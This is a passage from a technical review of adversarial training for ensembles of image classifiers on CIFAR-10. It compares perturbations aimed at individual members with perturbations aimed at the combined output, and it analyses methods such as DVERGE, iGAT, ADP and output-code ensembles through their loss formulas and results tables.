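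The experiment covers only one code, one network design and one dataset. Elsewhere in the paper, Philippon and Gagné test 32-bit and 64-bit codes and a second dataset, Fashion-MNIST, but without adversarial training. They also don't adversarially train an ordinary network or a soft-voting ensemble for comparison. The single wide network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8%, slightly more than any ensemble in the table. Their network was larger and the attack shorter, so the comparison isn't fair, but it does mean that the experiment shows how to train an output-code ensemble without giving a reason to prefer one.

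### What the separate attacks cost

Sixteen attacks sound 16 times as expensive as one. In fact the two approaches cost about the same, because the gradient of the combined output has to pass through all 16 networks as well. One step of the shared attack is one pass through each of 16 networks. One step of the 16 separate attacks is also one pass through each of 16 networks, only with a different image in each. (A pass here means computing the output and then the gradient.)

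Either method needs 16(K + 1) passes per image for K attack steps and one training step, which is 48 passes with two attack steps and 176 with ten. The member-specific version with two steps therefore used just over a quarter of the computation of the ensemble-level version with ten, and it performed better on both clean and altered images.

Separate training is also easier to organise, because no member's training depends on another's outputs. A developer can train the members on different machines, or one after another on a machine that has room for only one. A shared attack can also run on several machines, but they have to exchange outputs at every PGD step. Zhang and colleagues report that one epoch of ordinary adversarial training for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 71 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. At that rate, 100 epochs take about two hours, so five separate members would take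 about ten hours on one processor, or two hours on five.

Separate and shared attacks no longer take equal compute when members share layers. In the ensemble of Song and colleagues, each of the 30 members is a ResNet-20 with nine residual units, and all members share the first eight. Each step of a shared attack runs the common part once and then the 30 short branches. If each unit takes about the same compute, that is 8/9 + 30/9, or about 4.2 complete networks. Thirty separate attacks process 30 different images, so each step runs the common part 30 times, which is equivalent to running 30 complete networks. Separate attacks would then take about seven times as much compute. The members would also not be independent, since each one's training step would change the layers the others use.

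It is not clear whether ensemble members should share layers at all. Song and colleagues found that sharing helped. Without adversarial training, their ensemble kept 71.6% accuracy under PGD with shared layers and 51.1% without, which they attribute to overfitting, since the version without sharing had almost 17 times as many parameters. Philippon and Gagné found the opposite, also without adversarial training. Accuracy under attack was 26.4% for independent members, 7.1% when pairs shared layers and 1.4% when groups of four did. The two papers use different networks, codes and training, any of which could explain the disagreement. If Philippon and Gagné are right, sharing layers saves computation but greatly reduces robustness. Ensembles worth training would then normally have independent members, and attacking those separately takes the same computation as attacking the combined output.

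### Later tests

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the comparison on output-code ensembles. Chou and Chen cite Philippon and Gagné, but they study how to learn the code from the data and leave combining this with adversarial training to future work. On CIFAR-10, the most robust of their learned codes kept 14.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. A better code evidently helps, but it doesn't look like a replacement for adversarial training.

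There is more evidence for ensembles whose members all have the same task, though most of it comes from papers with other aims. *LOTOS* (2024) adversarially trains each member of three-member ensembles and reports that penalizing similar layers makes the ensembles more robust to black-box attacks. It does not compare training each member this way with training against attacks on the combined output.

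Two papers on *randomised ensembles* are more informative. A randomised ensemble picks one member at random for each input and uses only that member's prediction. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) builds one from eight ResNet-20s that differ only because each starts from random parameters and is adversarially trained separately. Each has about 62% robust accuracy when the perturbation's overall length is limited, and choosing at random among all eight adds less than 3 percentage points. The paper still recommends this simple ensemble as a baseline for future training methods.

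*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) follows that advice. It compares separately trained members with BARRE, a method that trains them one after another. Each new member in BARRE starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on perturbations computed against all the members so far, including itself. The robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, at a limit of 8/255, are as follows:

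| Network | Members | One network | Separate training | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

Separate training achieved roughly 70 to 90% of BARRE's improvement. BARRE did better each time, and also in the paper's three experiments on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. These results somewhat weaken the case for separate attacks. Any member of a randomised ensemble may have to classify an input on its own, so the robustness of individual members should matter most in this setting.

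But the lead is small, between 0.3 and 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, and it may not come from the perturbations. Each BARRE member starts as a copy of the previous one, so the later members have had much more training. When Zhang and colleagues tested their own sequential method with and without such copying, copying added 0.3 points of robust accuracy for five members. That would account for the whole lead with MobileNetV1, but not with ResNet-20.

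For soft-voting ensembles, the results of Li and colleagues appear to support separate attacks strongly on CIFAR-10 but only weakly on CIFAR-100. They ran the six earlier methods on ensembles of three ResNet-20s. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.3% (DVERGE), 46.0% (LAFED) and 47.7% (FASTEN) for the three methods that attack members, and 36.1% (ADP), 34.7% (GAL) and 39.1% (TRS) for the three that attack the combined output. The weakest method that attacks members was therefore about 5 points ahead of the best one that attacks the combined output. On CIFAR-100, that gap was less than 1 point.

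The methods differ in the extra terms they add to the loss as well as in their optimisers, and another result in the same paper suggests that these differences matter more than the choice of attack. When Li and colleagues removed all the extra terms from their own method, leaving plain training on ensemble-level perturbations with member losses, it kept 56.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 51.4% for FASTEN. So within a single paper, methods that attack the combined output scored both well below and well above those that attack members.

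The 56.4% may be too high. The pairs of ResNet-20s that Wang and colleagues trained scored only 47 to 48% under an attack of the same length, and a third member is unlikely to add 8 points. Li and colleagues don't report AutoAttack results for the stripped-down version, which would have helped check the figure. They could also have made a clean comparison on ordinary ensembles with one more training run, using the same networks, losses and optimisers but attacking each member separately.

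## Methods that combine the two approaches

Developers can combine attacks on the members with attacks on the combined output, or modify either one. Li and colleagues train every member on ensemble-level perturbations but give some images more weight than others. Deng and Mu (*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, 2023) train only one member on each ensemble-level perturbation. Cui and colleagues attack the members first and then the whole ensemble. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*DVERGE*, 2020) and Bui and colleagues train members on perturbations that target other members.

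| Method | What the attack targets | Who trains on the result | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The combined output | Every member | Member loss, with extra weight where the others disagree |
| Deng and Mu | The combined output | One member per image | Member loss, plus a penalty on confident errors |
| Cui and colleagues | Each member, then the most confident member | Every member, but mainly the one that does best | One shared loss |
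| Yang and colleagues | A hidden layer of each member | All the other members | Member loss |
| Bui and colleagues | Each member | That member, and the others in a way that depends on whether they are right | Member loss |

### Extra weight where the other members disagree

In an ensemble of three classifiers, a, b and c, the vote of a rarely changes the outcome when b and c both recognise a perturbed photograph of a cat or both get it wrong. If only one of them is right, a has the deciding vote. Li and colleagues therefore give such photographs extra weight when they train a, and they train b and c in the same way.

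If x̃ is the image altered to fool the combined output, the loss of member a is:

$$L(p_a(\tilde x),y) \;+\; \lambda\, e^{\lambda|p_b(y|x)-p_c(y|x)|}\,\lVert p_a(x)-y\rVert^2 \;+\; \mu\, e^{\mu|p_b(y|\tilde x)-p_c(y|\tilde x)|}\,\lVert p_a(\tilde x)-p_a(x)\rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual member loss on the altered image. The second pulls a's prediction on the original image towards the correct label, and the third pulls a's prediction on the altered image towards its prediction on the original. Both exponentials grow with the gap between the probabilities that b and c assign to the true label.

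Suppose μ is 5, and b and c assign "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the altered photograph. The weight of the third term is then 5 × e⁴, or about 273. If b and c assign 0.5 and 0.4 instead, the weight is about 8. The value of μ strongly affects these weights because it is both a multiplier and part of the exponent. With μ at 1, they would be about 2.2 and 1.1.

An earlier version used a yes-or-no test of whether b and c disagreed. This version also improved robustness, but training was slow, which Li and colleagues attribute to sudden jumps in the loss. The exponential changes smoothly and never falls below 1.

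They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with three ResNet-20s, against methods that they class as attacking each member:

| Method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, λ = 1, μ = 5 | 85.74% | 59.25% | 51.75% |
| The same without its added terms | 85.51% | 56.36% | – |
| FASTEN | 81.21% | 51.44% | 47.71% |
| LAFED | 86.94% | 49.24% | 46.04% |
| DVERGE | 85.38% | 48.72% | 44.27% |

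Under PGD, the full method is 7.8 points ahead of FASTEN. Training on ensemble-level perturbations without the distance terms accounts for 4.9 of those points. Adding the two distance terms with constant weights contributes another 2.1, and making the weights depend on disagreement contributes only 0.8. Setting λ to 5 and μ to 1 raises clean accuracy to 89.14% but lowers accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.74%, slightly below FASTEN.

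The 4.9-point gap may not come from attacking the combined output, because the rival methods differ in other ways besides their extra loss terms. None of the three simply trains each member on its own perturbations. DVERGE trains each member largely on images that mislead the other members, and its original experiments with three members allowed changes of up to 0.07, more than twice the usual limit. FASTEN's published training command makes its images in a single step of 0.06. Li and colleagues also added their distance terms to FASTEN, which raised its accuracy under PGD only from 51.44% to 52.57%, so those terms don't explain the gap, but any of the other differences could.

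Another experiment gives further reason to doubt the 56.36%. Yang and colleagues also trained three ResNet-20s on ensemble-level perturbations, and measured 77.2% accuracy on clean images and 48.2% under a 50-step PGD attack. The corresponding figures in the table are both about 8 points higher. The longer attack may explain some of the difference in robust accuracy, but not the difference on clean images. Elsewhere in their paper, Li and colleagues print identical results for GAL on two different ensembles, and they do the same for TRS. This is probably a copying error.

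### One member for each ensemble-level perturbation

Deng and Mu call their method iGAT, and it fine-tunes an ensemble that another method has already trained. PGD attacks the combined output, and each altered image then goes to just one member, usually one that already handles it fairly well. To choose, they rank the N members by the probability they give the true label. The member with rank r receives the image with this probability:

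$$\frac{2^{N-r}}{2^N-1}$$

If a, b and c give "cat" 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, their chances of receiving the photograph are 57%, 29% and 14%. With the eight members that Deng and Mu used, the best member receives an image about half the time and the worst less than once in 200.

The rule makes more sense if members are supposed to specialise, though it may seem backwards because the worst member has the most to learn from the image. Deng and Mu's supplementary material has a small example with two similar inputs from different classes, here called a cat and a dog. Member a gives "cat" 0.90 for the cat but also 0.64 for the dog. Member b gives "dog" 0.89 for the dog but also 0.63 for the cat. Each member classifies only one of the two correctly, but their average classifies both correctly, with 0.635 for "cat" on the first image and 0.625 for "dog" on the second.

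The average succeeds because each member is more confident where it is right, as Grefenstette and colleagues suspected of their own ensemble. Deng and Mu prove that if members are less confident when they are wrong, two make fewer errors than one on such pairs of images. Their proof covers only two fully connected networks and doesn't explain why trained networks would meet this assumption. The distribution rule is meant to keep the assumption true during training.

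iGAT also adds a penalty for images that the ensemble gets wrong:

$$-\log\Big(1-\max_{m,k}\,p_m(k\mid x)\Big)$$

The penalty is meant to reduce the most confident wrong answer of any member m, but as printed, the maximum runs over all classes k, including the correct one. Suppose member a correctly gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, but b and c outvote it by giving "dog" 0.8 each. The largest probability is then a's correct 0.9, and the penalty lowers it. An implementation should probably exclude the true class from the maximum.

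Deng and Mu applied iGAT to four existing methods, with eight ResNet-20s per ensemble and soft voting. The results on CIFAR-10 were very uneven:

| Original method | Clean accuracy, before and after | AutoAttack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 82.1% → 85.0% | 35.5% → 40.4% |
| CLDL | 84.2% → 85.1% | 37.0% → 37.1% |
| DVERGE | 85.1% → 85.5% | 39.2% → 39.5% |
| Synergy-of-Experts | 82.2% → 81.1% | 32.7% → 34.5% |

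The improvement of "up to 17%" in the abstract is relative. It refers to ADP's accuracy under PGD, which rose from 39.6% to 46.3%, or by 6.6 points.

With iGAT, ADP gained almost 5 points under AutoAttack and DVERGE gained 0.3. ADP already attacks the combined output, whereas DVERGE attacks individual members, so DVERGE should have gained more if the main weakness of member-level methods were a lack of ensemble-level perturbations. DVERGE started from a higher level, which may have left less room for improvement, but the result does not support the idea that it lacks these perturbations.

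For ADP, Deng and Mu also varied the distribution rule and measured accuracy under PGD:

| Version of iGAT | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Favouring the worst member instead of the best | 41.3% |
| Choosing a member at random | 42.6% |
| Always choosing the best member | 44.2% |
| Favouring the best member, without the penalty | 42.3% |
| Favouring the best member, with the penalty | 46.3% |

So it matters which member receives the image, and always choosing the best member is less effective than giving the others some chance of receiving it. The penalty contributes about as much as the rule, since removing it lowers the score by 4 points. The table doesn't include a version in which every member trains on every altered image, as in the method of Li and colleagues. Without it, we can't tell whether distributing the images makes the ensemble more robust than sharing them, or only reduces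 the computation needed for training.

### Letting the most confident member answer

Cui and colleagues take specialisation further and give up voting. In a majority vote of three, at least two members must withstand the same perturbation, which they regard as a waste of capacity. In Synergy-of-Experts, only one member has to be right, provided that the ensemble picks that member.

Each member therefore outputs its class probabilities and an estimate of the probability it has assigned to the true label. The estimate is needed because the true label is known in training but not at test time. The ensemble uses only the prediction of the member with the highest estimate.

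Training has two phases. In the first, all members train on every member-specific perturbation with this shared loss, where $\ell_j$ is the loss of member j on the image:

$$-\sigma \ln \sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp(-\ell_j/\sigma)$$

When σ is small, the gradient goes almost entirely to the member that does best. Suppose members a, b and c assign the true label probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With σ at 0.25, their shares of the correction are 91%, 9% and almost nothing. With σ at 1, the shares are 60%, 33% and 7%, the same as under the joint loss of soft voting. They match because, with the cross-entropy loss, $\exp(-\ell_j)$ is the probability that member j gives the true label, so at σ = 1 the formula equals the joint loss of a soft-voting ensemble minus the constant ln M. The first phase would then be exactly a case of member-specific perturbations with a joint loss.

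Attacks on single members can miss an image that fools every member without being the worst case for any of them. In the second phase, PGD therefore attacks the ensemble's output. At each step it targets whichever member is most confident, so the target can change from step to step. All members train on the resulting images with a shared loss.

To support the design, Cui and colleagues prove that an ideal selector, which always picks the member with the lowest loss, is at least as accurate as a majority vote. The result doesn't hold for soft voting, which averages the members' probabilities. Suppose all three members give "cat" 0.4 for an image of a cat, but member a gives "dog" 0.5, member b gives "truck" 0.5 and member c gives "ship" 0.5. Every member is wrong, so no selector can succeed, but the average is highest for "cat", at 0.4 against 0.17 for each of the others.

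They trained ResNet-20s separately for each perturbation limit and attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 50 steps of PGD from five random starts. At a limit of 0.03, their method kept 47.8% accuracy, compared with 41.1% for DVERGE and 40.8% for ADP. They also tried attacks that target the class probabilities and the confidence estimates together. The stronger of these reduced the 47.8% to 45.6%, so the selector is not easy to exploit, at least with the attacks they tried.

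The table of results doesn't include an ensemble with ordinary adversarial training, but Yang and colleagues had already tested such ensembles with the same attack settings. Trained on ensemble-level perturbations, three ResNet-20s kept 48.2% accuracy at the same limit and eight kept 48.9%. Their clean accuracies were also similar, at 77.2% and 79.4% against 80.2% for Synergy-of-Experts. So far, using two training phases and a selector seems to have improved little on ordinary adversarial training with a vote.

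Deng and Mu's results are less favourable still. Before fine-tuning, the ensemble trained by Synergy-of-Experts had the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack of the four in their table. Its accuracy fell from 32.7% to 18.4% when they used the highest probability that any member gave each class instead of the average. This suggests that the members depend heavily on a good selector, although neither rule uses the confidence estimates, so these results don't test the complete method.

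### Training members on one another's weaknesses

DVERGE is meant to limit the transfer of adversarial perturbations between ensemble members. If members had different weaknesses, a perturbation that fooled one would leave enough others correct to outvote it. Yang and colleagues therefore train each member to resist perturbations that fool the others.

Take a photograph of a truck, $x_s$, and one of a cat, x. The attack alters the truck within the limit ε until a hidden layer l of member b responds to it much as it responds to the cat:

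$$x'_b = \arg\min_{z}\; \lVert f_b^{\,l}(z) - f_b^{\,l}(x)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - x_s\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

A person still sees a truck in the altered photograph, but b tends to predict "cat". Members a and c then train on the photograph with the label "truck", and b does not. Likewise, b trains on the images that mislead a and c. The layer l changes at random from epoch to epoch so that the members don't adapt to any particular layer.

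The method gives the members different weaknesses. In an ensemble of three, only 3 to 6% of the perturbations that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60 to 70% for ADP. The method worked less well in a larger ensemble. With five members and a training limit of 0.07, 79% of the perturbations made for one member fooled a particular other member.

Yet a white-box attacker doesn't have to rely on transfer and can look for a perturbation that works on several members at once. Yang and colleagues therefore also combined the DVERGE loss with ordinary adversarial training, in which each member trains on its own perturbations as well. The table shows robust accuracy at a limit of 0.03. In the black-box test, the attacker had 30 tries per image, all made with other ensembles:

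| Training | Members | Clean | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE alone | 3 | 91.3% | 51.0% | 2.2% |
| Ensemble-level perturbations alone | 3 | 77.2% | 73.2% | 48.2% |
| DVERGE with member-specific perturbations | 3 | 81.4% | 75.3% | 44.1% |
| DVERGE alone | 8 | 91.1% | 65.0% | 10.7% |
| Ensemble-level perturbations alone | 8 | 79.4% | 74.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE with member-specific perturbations | 8 | 85.0% | 76.8% | 40.8% |

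DVERGE alone offers almost no protection against a white-box attack. Adding it to adversarial training improves clean accuracy and resistance to transfer attacks, but lowers white-box accuracy by 4 points with three members and 8 with eight. The drop grows because the DVERGE loss sums over all the other members, so it outweighs the adversarial loss more in a larger ensemble. Li and colleagues also found that plain training on ensemble-level perturbations beat DVERGE under white-box attack. The DVERGE loss could explain that result even if member-specific perturbations are no worse than ensemble-level ones.

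In an appendix, Yang and colleagues explain that they attack the whole ensemble in the rows without DVERGE and each member in the combined method because each choice gave the best robustness in its own case. So for ordinary adversarial training of a soft-voting ensemble, they apparently tried both attacks and got better robustness by attacking the whole ensemble. This is close to the comparison that other papers lack, but Yang and colleagues don't give the exact loss or the results for the attack that did worse, so the size of the difference is unknown.

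*LAFED* (2024) continues this line of work and aims to make members' hidden features more diverse. It argues that earlier methods fail to increase diversity as the ensemble grows. FASTEN focuses on speed, altering each image in one step instead of the ten that DVERGE uses.

Bui and colleagues also train members on each other's perturbations, but they don't ask every member to get every image right. Let $x_i$ be the image altered to fool member i, and q the probability that member n gives the true label on it. For an ensemble of M members, the loss of member n is:

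$$L(p_n(x),y) + L(p_n(x_n),y) + \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{i\ne n}\Big[\,q\,L(p_n(x_i),y) - (1-q)\,H(p_n(x_i))\Big]$$

The first two terms train the member on the original image and on its own perturbation. The bracket covers perturbations made for the other members. When q is high, the member mostly learns to keep giving the right answer, which the paper calls promoting. When q is low, it mostly learns to raise the entropy H, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the classes, so that in effect it abstains when it would be wrong. The paper calls this demoting.

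Suppose an attack on member a alters a photograph of a cat, and a, after some training, gives "cat" 0.5 and "dog" 0.3. If member b gives "cat" 0.1 and "dog" 0.8, the averages are 0.3 for "cat" and 0.55 for "dog", so the ensemble is wrong. If b has instead learned to give each of the ten classes 0.1, the averages are 0.3 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", so the ensemble is right even though b hasn't learned to recognise the cat.

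The full loss improves only modestly on the stripped-down version used in the earlier comparison with joint training. It raised accuracy under 100 steps of PGD by 1.3 points with two members and by 2.3 with three. Under AutoAttack the gains were 0.7 and 0.4 points, too small to mean much on 1,000 images, and on CIFAR-100 the full loss did very slightly worse. The stripped-down version already had most of the method's advantage over joint training. Promoting and demoting also seem to depend on each other, because neither improved accuracy under PGD when used alone.

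Strong demoting without promoting raised the clean accuracy of a pair from 75.8% to 86.0% but cut its accuracy under AutoAttack from 29.2% to 0.2%. Bui and colleagues propose using this setting to detect attacks instead of resisting them, since the members become visibly uncertain on altered images. In their tests, it detected PGD and two similar attacks very reliably. They don't report a test against an attacker who also tries to keep the members confident, which would be the obvious way to avoid detection.

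Training is slower because every member has to process every other member's perturbations. With ResNet-20s, an epoch took 356 seconds for two members and 546 for three, about 1.7 times as long as joint adversarial training. *To Tackle Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses a method based on the Fourier transform to alter the members' training data and give them different weaknesses, so they don't need to communicate during training.

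## Does an attack on the combined output test every member?

Philippon and Gagné object that a perturbation computed against the combined output gives some members little to learn from. Whether they are right depends partly on the voting rule, which determines how strongly the attack targets each member. It also depends on whether a perturbation aimed at one member also affects the others.

### How soft voting divides the attack

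With soft voting and the cross-entropy loss, an attack on the vote follows a weighted average of the members' loss gradients, where member m has weight $w_m = p_m(y)/\sum_j p_j(y)$. This follows from $\nabla_x p_m(y) = -p_m(y)\,\nabla_x L(p_m,y)$, which holds because L is minus the logarithm of p. The weight is large for members that still classify the image correctly, but their gradients shrink as they become more confident, so a member with a large weight may still contribute little to the attack.

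Two classes are enough to see the effect. Let $z_m$ be member m's logit for the true class minus its logit for the other class. As $z_m$ falls, the member's own loss rises at the rate $1-p_m$, where $p_m$ is short for $p_m(y)$. In an attack on the vote, the pull on $z_m$ is therefore:

$$w_m(1-p_m) = \frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Here are the values for members that give the true label probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05:

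| | Member a | Member b | Member c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true label | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Weight in the soft vote | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Pull on the logit, attack on the soft vote | 0.058 | 0.155 | 0.031 |
| Pull on the logit, attack on that member alone | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Pull on the logit, attack on averaged logits | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

In the attack on the soft vote, member b, which is undecided, receives nearly two thirds of the total pull. Member a, which is confident and right, receives about a quarter, and member c, which is already wrong, receives about an eighth.

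Member a also has a small pull when it is attacked alone, but this doesn't weaken the attack, because PGD uses only the sign of each slope and takes full-sized steps however small the gradient is. In a shared attack, each sign depends on the members' combined slopes. A member with a small share determines which way a colour value moves only where the other members nearly cancel out or where its own logit is unusually sensitive to that value.

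The shares change as the attack proceeds. If PGD pushes b down to 0.05, the ensemble is wrong, but a training attack normally continues for a fixed number of steps, and a now receives about half of the pull. If a had started at 0.999 instead of 0.9, it would receive only about 1%. So a long enough attack can move from one member to the next, but it may never put much pressure on a member that is almost certain.

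### The same weights in training

If the developer also trains with a joint loss, the same weights scale each member's correction. In the example, c's weight is 0.03, but it would be a third if the loss were the average of the three member losses. The joint loss therefore makes c's correction about a tenth as large as the average loss would, even though c is the member that is wrong.

This could help explain why Grefenstette and colleagues found weak members in their ensemble. They trained with a momentum optimiser, which does not enlarge a member's updates when its gradients are small. An optimiser that rescales updates, such as Adam, might partly compensate for a member that is weak on most images, but it would not restore the balance between images.

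When each member trains on its own loss, the attack's weak push on c does little harm. Member c already misclassifies the image, so its loss is large and it learns from the image anyway. The problem is the confident member a, which may train on an image that is still easy for it. An attack on the combined output can therefore push weakly on both confident members and members that are already wrong, but only a joint loss also gives the latter little training signal.

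### Logit averaging

Averaging logits removes this imbalance. If the ensemble's probability of the true label is $F_y$, the pull on every member's logit is $(1-F_y)/M$, regardless of the member's confidence. In the example, $F_y$ is 0.47, so the pull on each member's logit is 0.18.

An attack on the combined output can leave some members right even when all members have equal weight. In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) attacked eight-member ensembles that average their members' logits. Their attack could fool the ensemble while most members were still right, presumably because a few members with extreme logits outweighed the rest. They also describe cases where an ordinary attack on the ensemble's loss fools most members but not the ensemble. They attribute this partly to members' gradients pointing in different directions and cancelling when added.

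### The output-code decoder

In the output-code ensemble of Philippon and Gagné, each member's output $z_j$ passes through a tanh function before the decoder compares the outputs with the codewords. Suppose only "cat" and "dog" are in contention for a photograph of a cat, and the decoder gives "dog" the probability q. The pull on member j is then:

$$2q\,(1-\tanh^2 z_j) \;\text{ if the two codewords differ at bit } j, \qquad 0 \;\text{ if they agree}$$

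The factor in brackets is 0.79 at z = 0.5, 0.42 at z = 1 and 0.01 at z = 3. If two members both matter for telling cats from dogs, the attack pushes the one at z = 0.5 about 80 times as hard as the one at z = 3. The factor is the same for z and −z, so the attack also stops pushing a member once it is confidently wrong.

The ensemble-level attack did worse than separate attacks in their comparison, possibly because of this decoder. If so, the experiment shows that the attack used a poor loss, not that members need separate perturbations.

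Other tests make the tanh alone a less convincing explanation. Philippon and Gagné removed the tanh when they attacked the 16-bit ensemble that had no adversarial training. Its accuracy under 200 steps of PGD was 26.4% with the tanh and 27.7% without it, so removing the tanh made the attack slightly weaker. Removing it did strengthen a different attack, which looks for the smallest overall change to the image, and lowered accuracy from 30.5% to 27.0%. But these tests measure how often the ensemble fails, and an attack can make the ensemble fail without testing every member. They are also weak evidence about a two-step attack used in training.

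The hinge loss in the separate attacks may give no gradient for a member that is correct by a margin of more than 1. Separate attacks would then fail to attack the same confident members that the tanh nearly removes from the shared attack. The tanh could still weaken the shared attack on members that are already wrong, whereas the hinge loss still gives its full gradient for those members.

Two training runs with a shared attack would help to separate the explanations. One would keep the codewords but drop the tanh, and the other would attack the sum of the hinge losses. If dropping the tanh raised robust accuracy to the level of separate attacks, the tanh would be the cause. If only the attack on the summed hinge losses reached that level, the likely cause would be that the decoder ignores members whose bits are the same for cats and dogs. If neither did, the cause would be sharing a perturbation.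 Philippon and Gagné report no such control for training.

### How many bits one attack flips

They did, however, count how many bits the ensembles trained without adversarial training got wrong on attacked images. In the 16-bit code, four wrong bits can be enough to change the prediction.

When members shared layers, the most common number of wrong bits was eight, the code's minimum distance. An attack produces eight wrong bits when it turns the whole codeword for "cat" into a neighbouring one for "dog". The other eight members are still right because their answer is the same for both classes.

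For 16 independent members, the distribution was much flatter, with a small peak around four wrong bits and none at eight. Philippon and Gagné see this as a sign of useful diversity, since the attacker fools fewer members at once. The result also supports their argument against shared perturbations, because when four bits are wrong, the other 12 members would train on an image they still classify correctly.

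A member can still learn from an attacked image when it gets its bit right. If the attack lowers its output from 3 to 0.5, for example, its hinge loss rises from 0 to 0.5. The counts don't include these cases. They also come from ensembles that had not yet learned to resist attacks, so they could differ during adversarial training.

### When one push moves every member

The weights matter less if the members have similar gradients. If a and b respond to each pixel in the same way, an attack that follows only b's gradient is just as effective against a. *PARL* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2021) gives an example using a photograph of a frog. Two classifiers that differed only in their random starting parameters had gradients in almost the same direction, while a classifier trained to have a different decision boundary had a gradient in a clearly different direction. This is only one photograph,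 but many ensembles consist of networks that differ only in their starting parameters.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) give a more general account in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*. They define an ensemble's diversity as the average of its members' worst losses, each under its own perturbation, minus the ensemble's worst loss under one shared perturbation. For the squared loss, they prove that calculating this diversity exactly is NP-hard even for two networks, so there is almost certainly no efficient general method.

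They therefore treat each network as a straight line near the image. If $f_m$ is the output of member m, a single number, and $\bar f$ is the average output, the diversity is then the sum of three terms:

$$\frac1M\sum_m (f_m-\bar f)^2 \;+\; \varepsilon^2\Big(\frac1M\sum_m\lVert\nabla f_m\rVert^2-\lVert\nabla\bar f\rVert^2\Big) \;+\; 2\varepsilon\Big(\frac1M\sum_m\lVert\nabla f_m\rVert\,|f_m-y|-\lVert\nabla\bar f\rVert\,|\bar f-y|\Big)$$

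The terms measure the spread of the predictions, the spread of the gradients and a combination of gradients and errors. When two members have identical gradients, the gradient spread is zero, because the same perturbation is the worst one for both. When their gradients are equal in size but opposite in direction, the average gradient is zero, and every change that makes one member's prediction worse improves the other's.

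Perpendicular gradients of equal size lie between these extremes. If the perturbation's overall length is limited and the attack follows the average gradient, each of M members moves $1/\sqrt M$ as far as it would under its own perturbation. That is 71% for two members, 58% for three and 25% for 16. A shared attack would still test both members of a pair fairly seriously, but it would test each of 16 such members only weakly.

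But the angle between gradients is not enough to predict the ensemble's loss. Guo and colleagues construct two pairs of members with the same angle and the same average worst loss of 24. The ensemble's worst loss is 8 for one pair and about 7.2 for the other. The gradient sizes differ, as do the members' errors on the unaltered input. In experiments on two CIFAR-10 classes, adding members lowered the ensemble's worst loss while the average angle hardly changed.

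Guo and colleagues train each member on its own PGD perturbations and add a term that encourages members to make different mistakes on them. If an attack pushes one member towards "dog", another towards "truck" and a third towards "ship", no wrong class gets many votes. On CIFAR-10, with eight ResNet-20s and a perturbation limit of 0.03, the full method kept 52.0% accuracy under a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, compared with 50.8% without the added term. Most of the robustness therefore came from training on member-specific perturbations, though Guo and colleagues did not run the same training with ensemble-level ones.

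### Transfer between members

Transfer experiments directly measure how often members fail on the same perturbation. Papers calculate this rate in different ways. *LOTOS* argues for a conditional probability, which is roughly the share of successful attacks on one classifier that also fool another. Suppose an attack fools classifier *a* on 40% of images, and half of those images also fool classifier *b*. The conditional rate is 50%, and 20% of all images fool both. If a stronger attack fools *a* on 80% of images and half of those still fool *b*, the conditional rate stays at 50%, but the share of all images that fool both doubles to 40%. *LOTOS* also notes that classifiers tend to share more adversarial examples as they become more accurate.

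Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, tested how well attacks transferred between each pair of members in ensembles of three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. They perturbed images to fool one member, changing them by at most 0.05, and tested the other members on those images. Attacks transferred less between members trained with their method, ADP, than between independently trained members, whether the attacker wanted any wrong class or a particular one.

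ADP leaves the members free to agree on the right class but separates the probabilities they give to the wrong ones. It adds this term, which training tries to make large:

$$\alpha H(F) + \beta \log\det(\tilde M^\top \tilde M)$$

Each column of $\tilde M$ holds one member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 when the columns are perpendicular and 0 when two are identical. The entropy H keeps some probability on the wrong classes so that there is something to separate. With three members and ten classes, the ideal solution gives each member three wrong classes of its own. For a picture of a cat, member a might spread its remaining probability over "dog", "frog" and "ship", while b and c split the other six classes between them.

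This makes the members somewhat less accurate on unaltered images but the ensemble slightly more accurate. The members' error rates rose from 8.3–8.7% to 9.3–9.9%, while the ensemble's fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. The reduction in transfer is limited. In the later DVERGE experiments, most perturbations that fooled one ADP member still fooled another.

Transfer can be high even when developers try to make the members different. Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, studied ensemble members that each received the images after a different shift, flip or rotation. PGD perturbations transferred between members at an average rate of 59.7%. Perturbations made for one member reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 32.6% on average.

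At such rates, the objection to shared perturbations is much weaker, because a perturbation not aimed at member a will often fool it anyway. The objection is stronger for ensembles whose members have different weaknesses, such as the three-member ensembles trained with DVERGE. It may also be stronger for output-code ensembles, because their members have different tasks.

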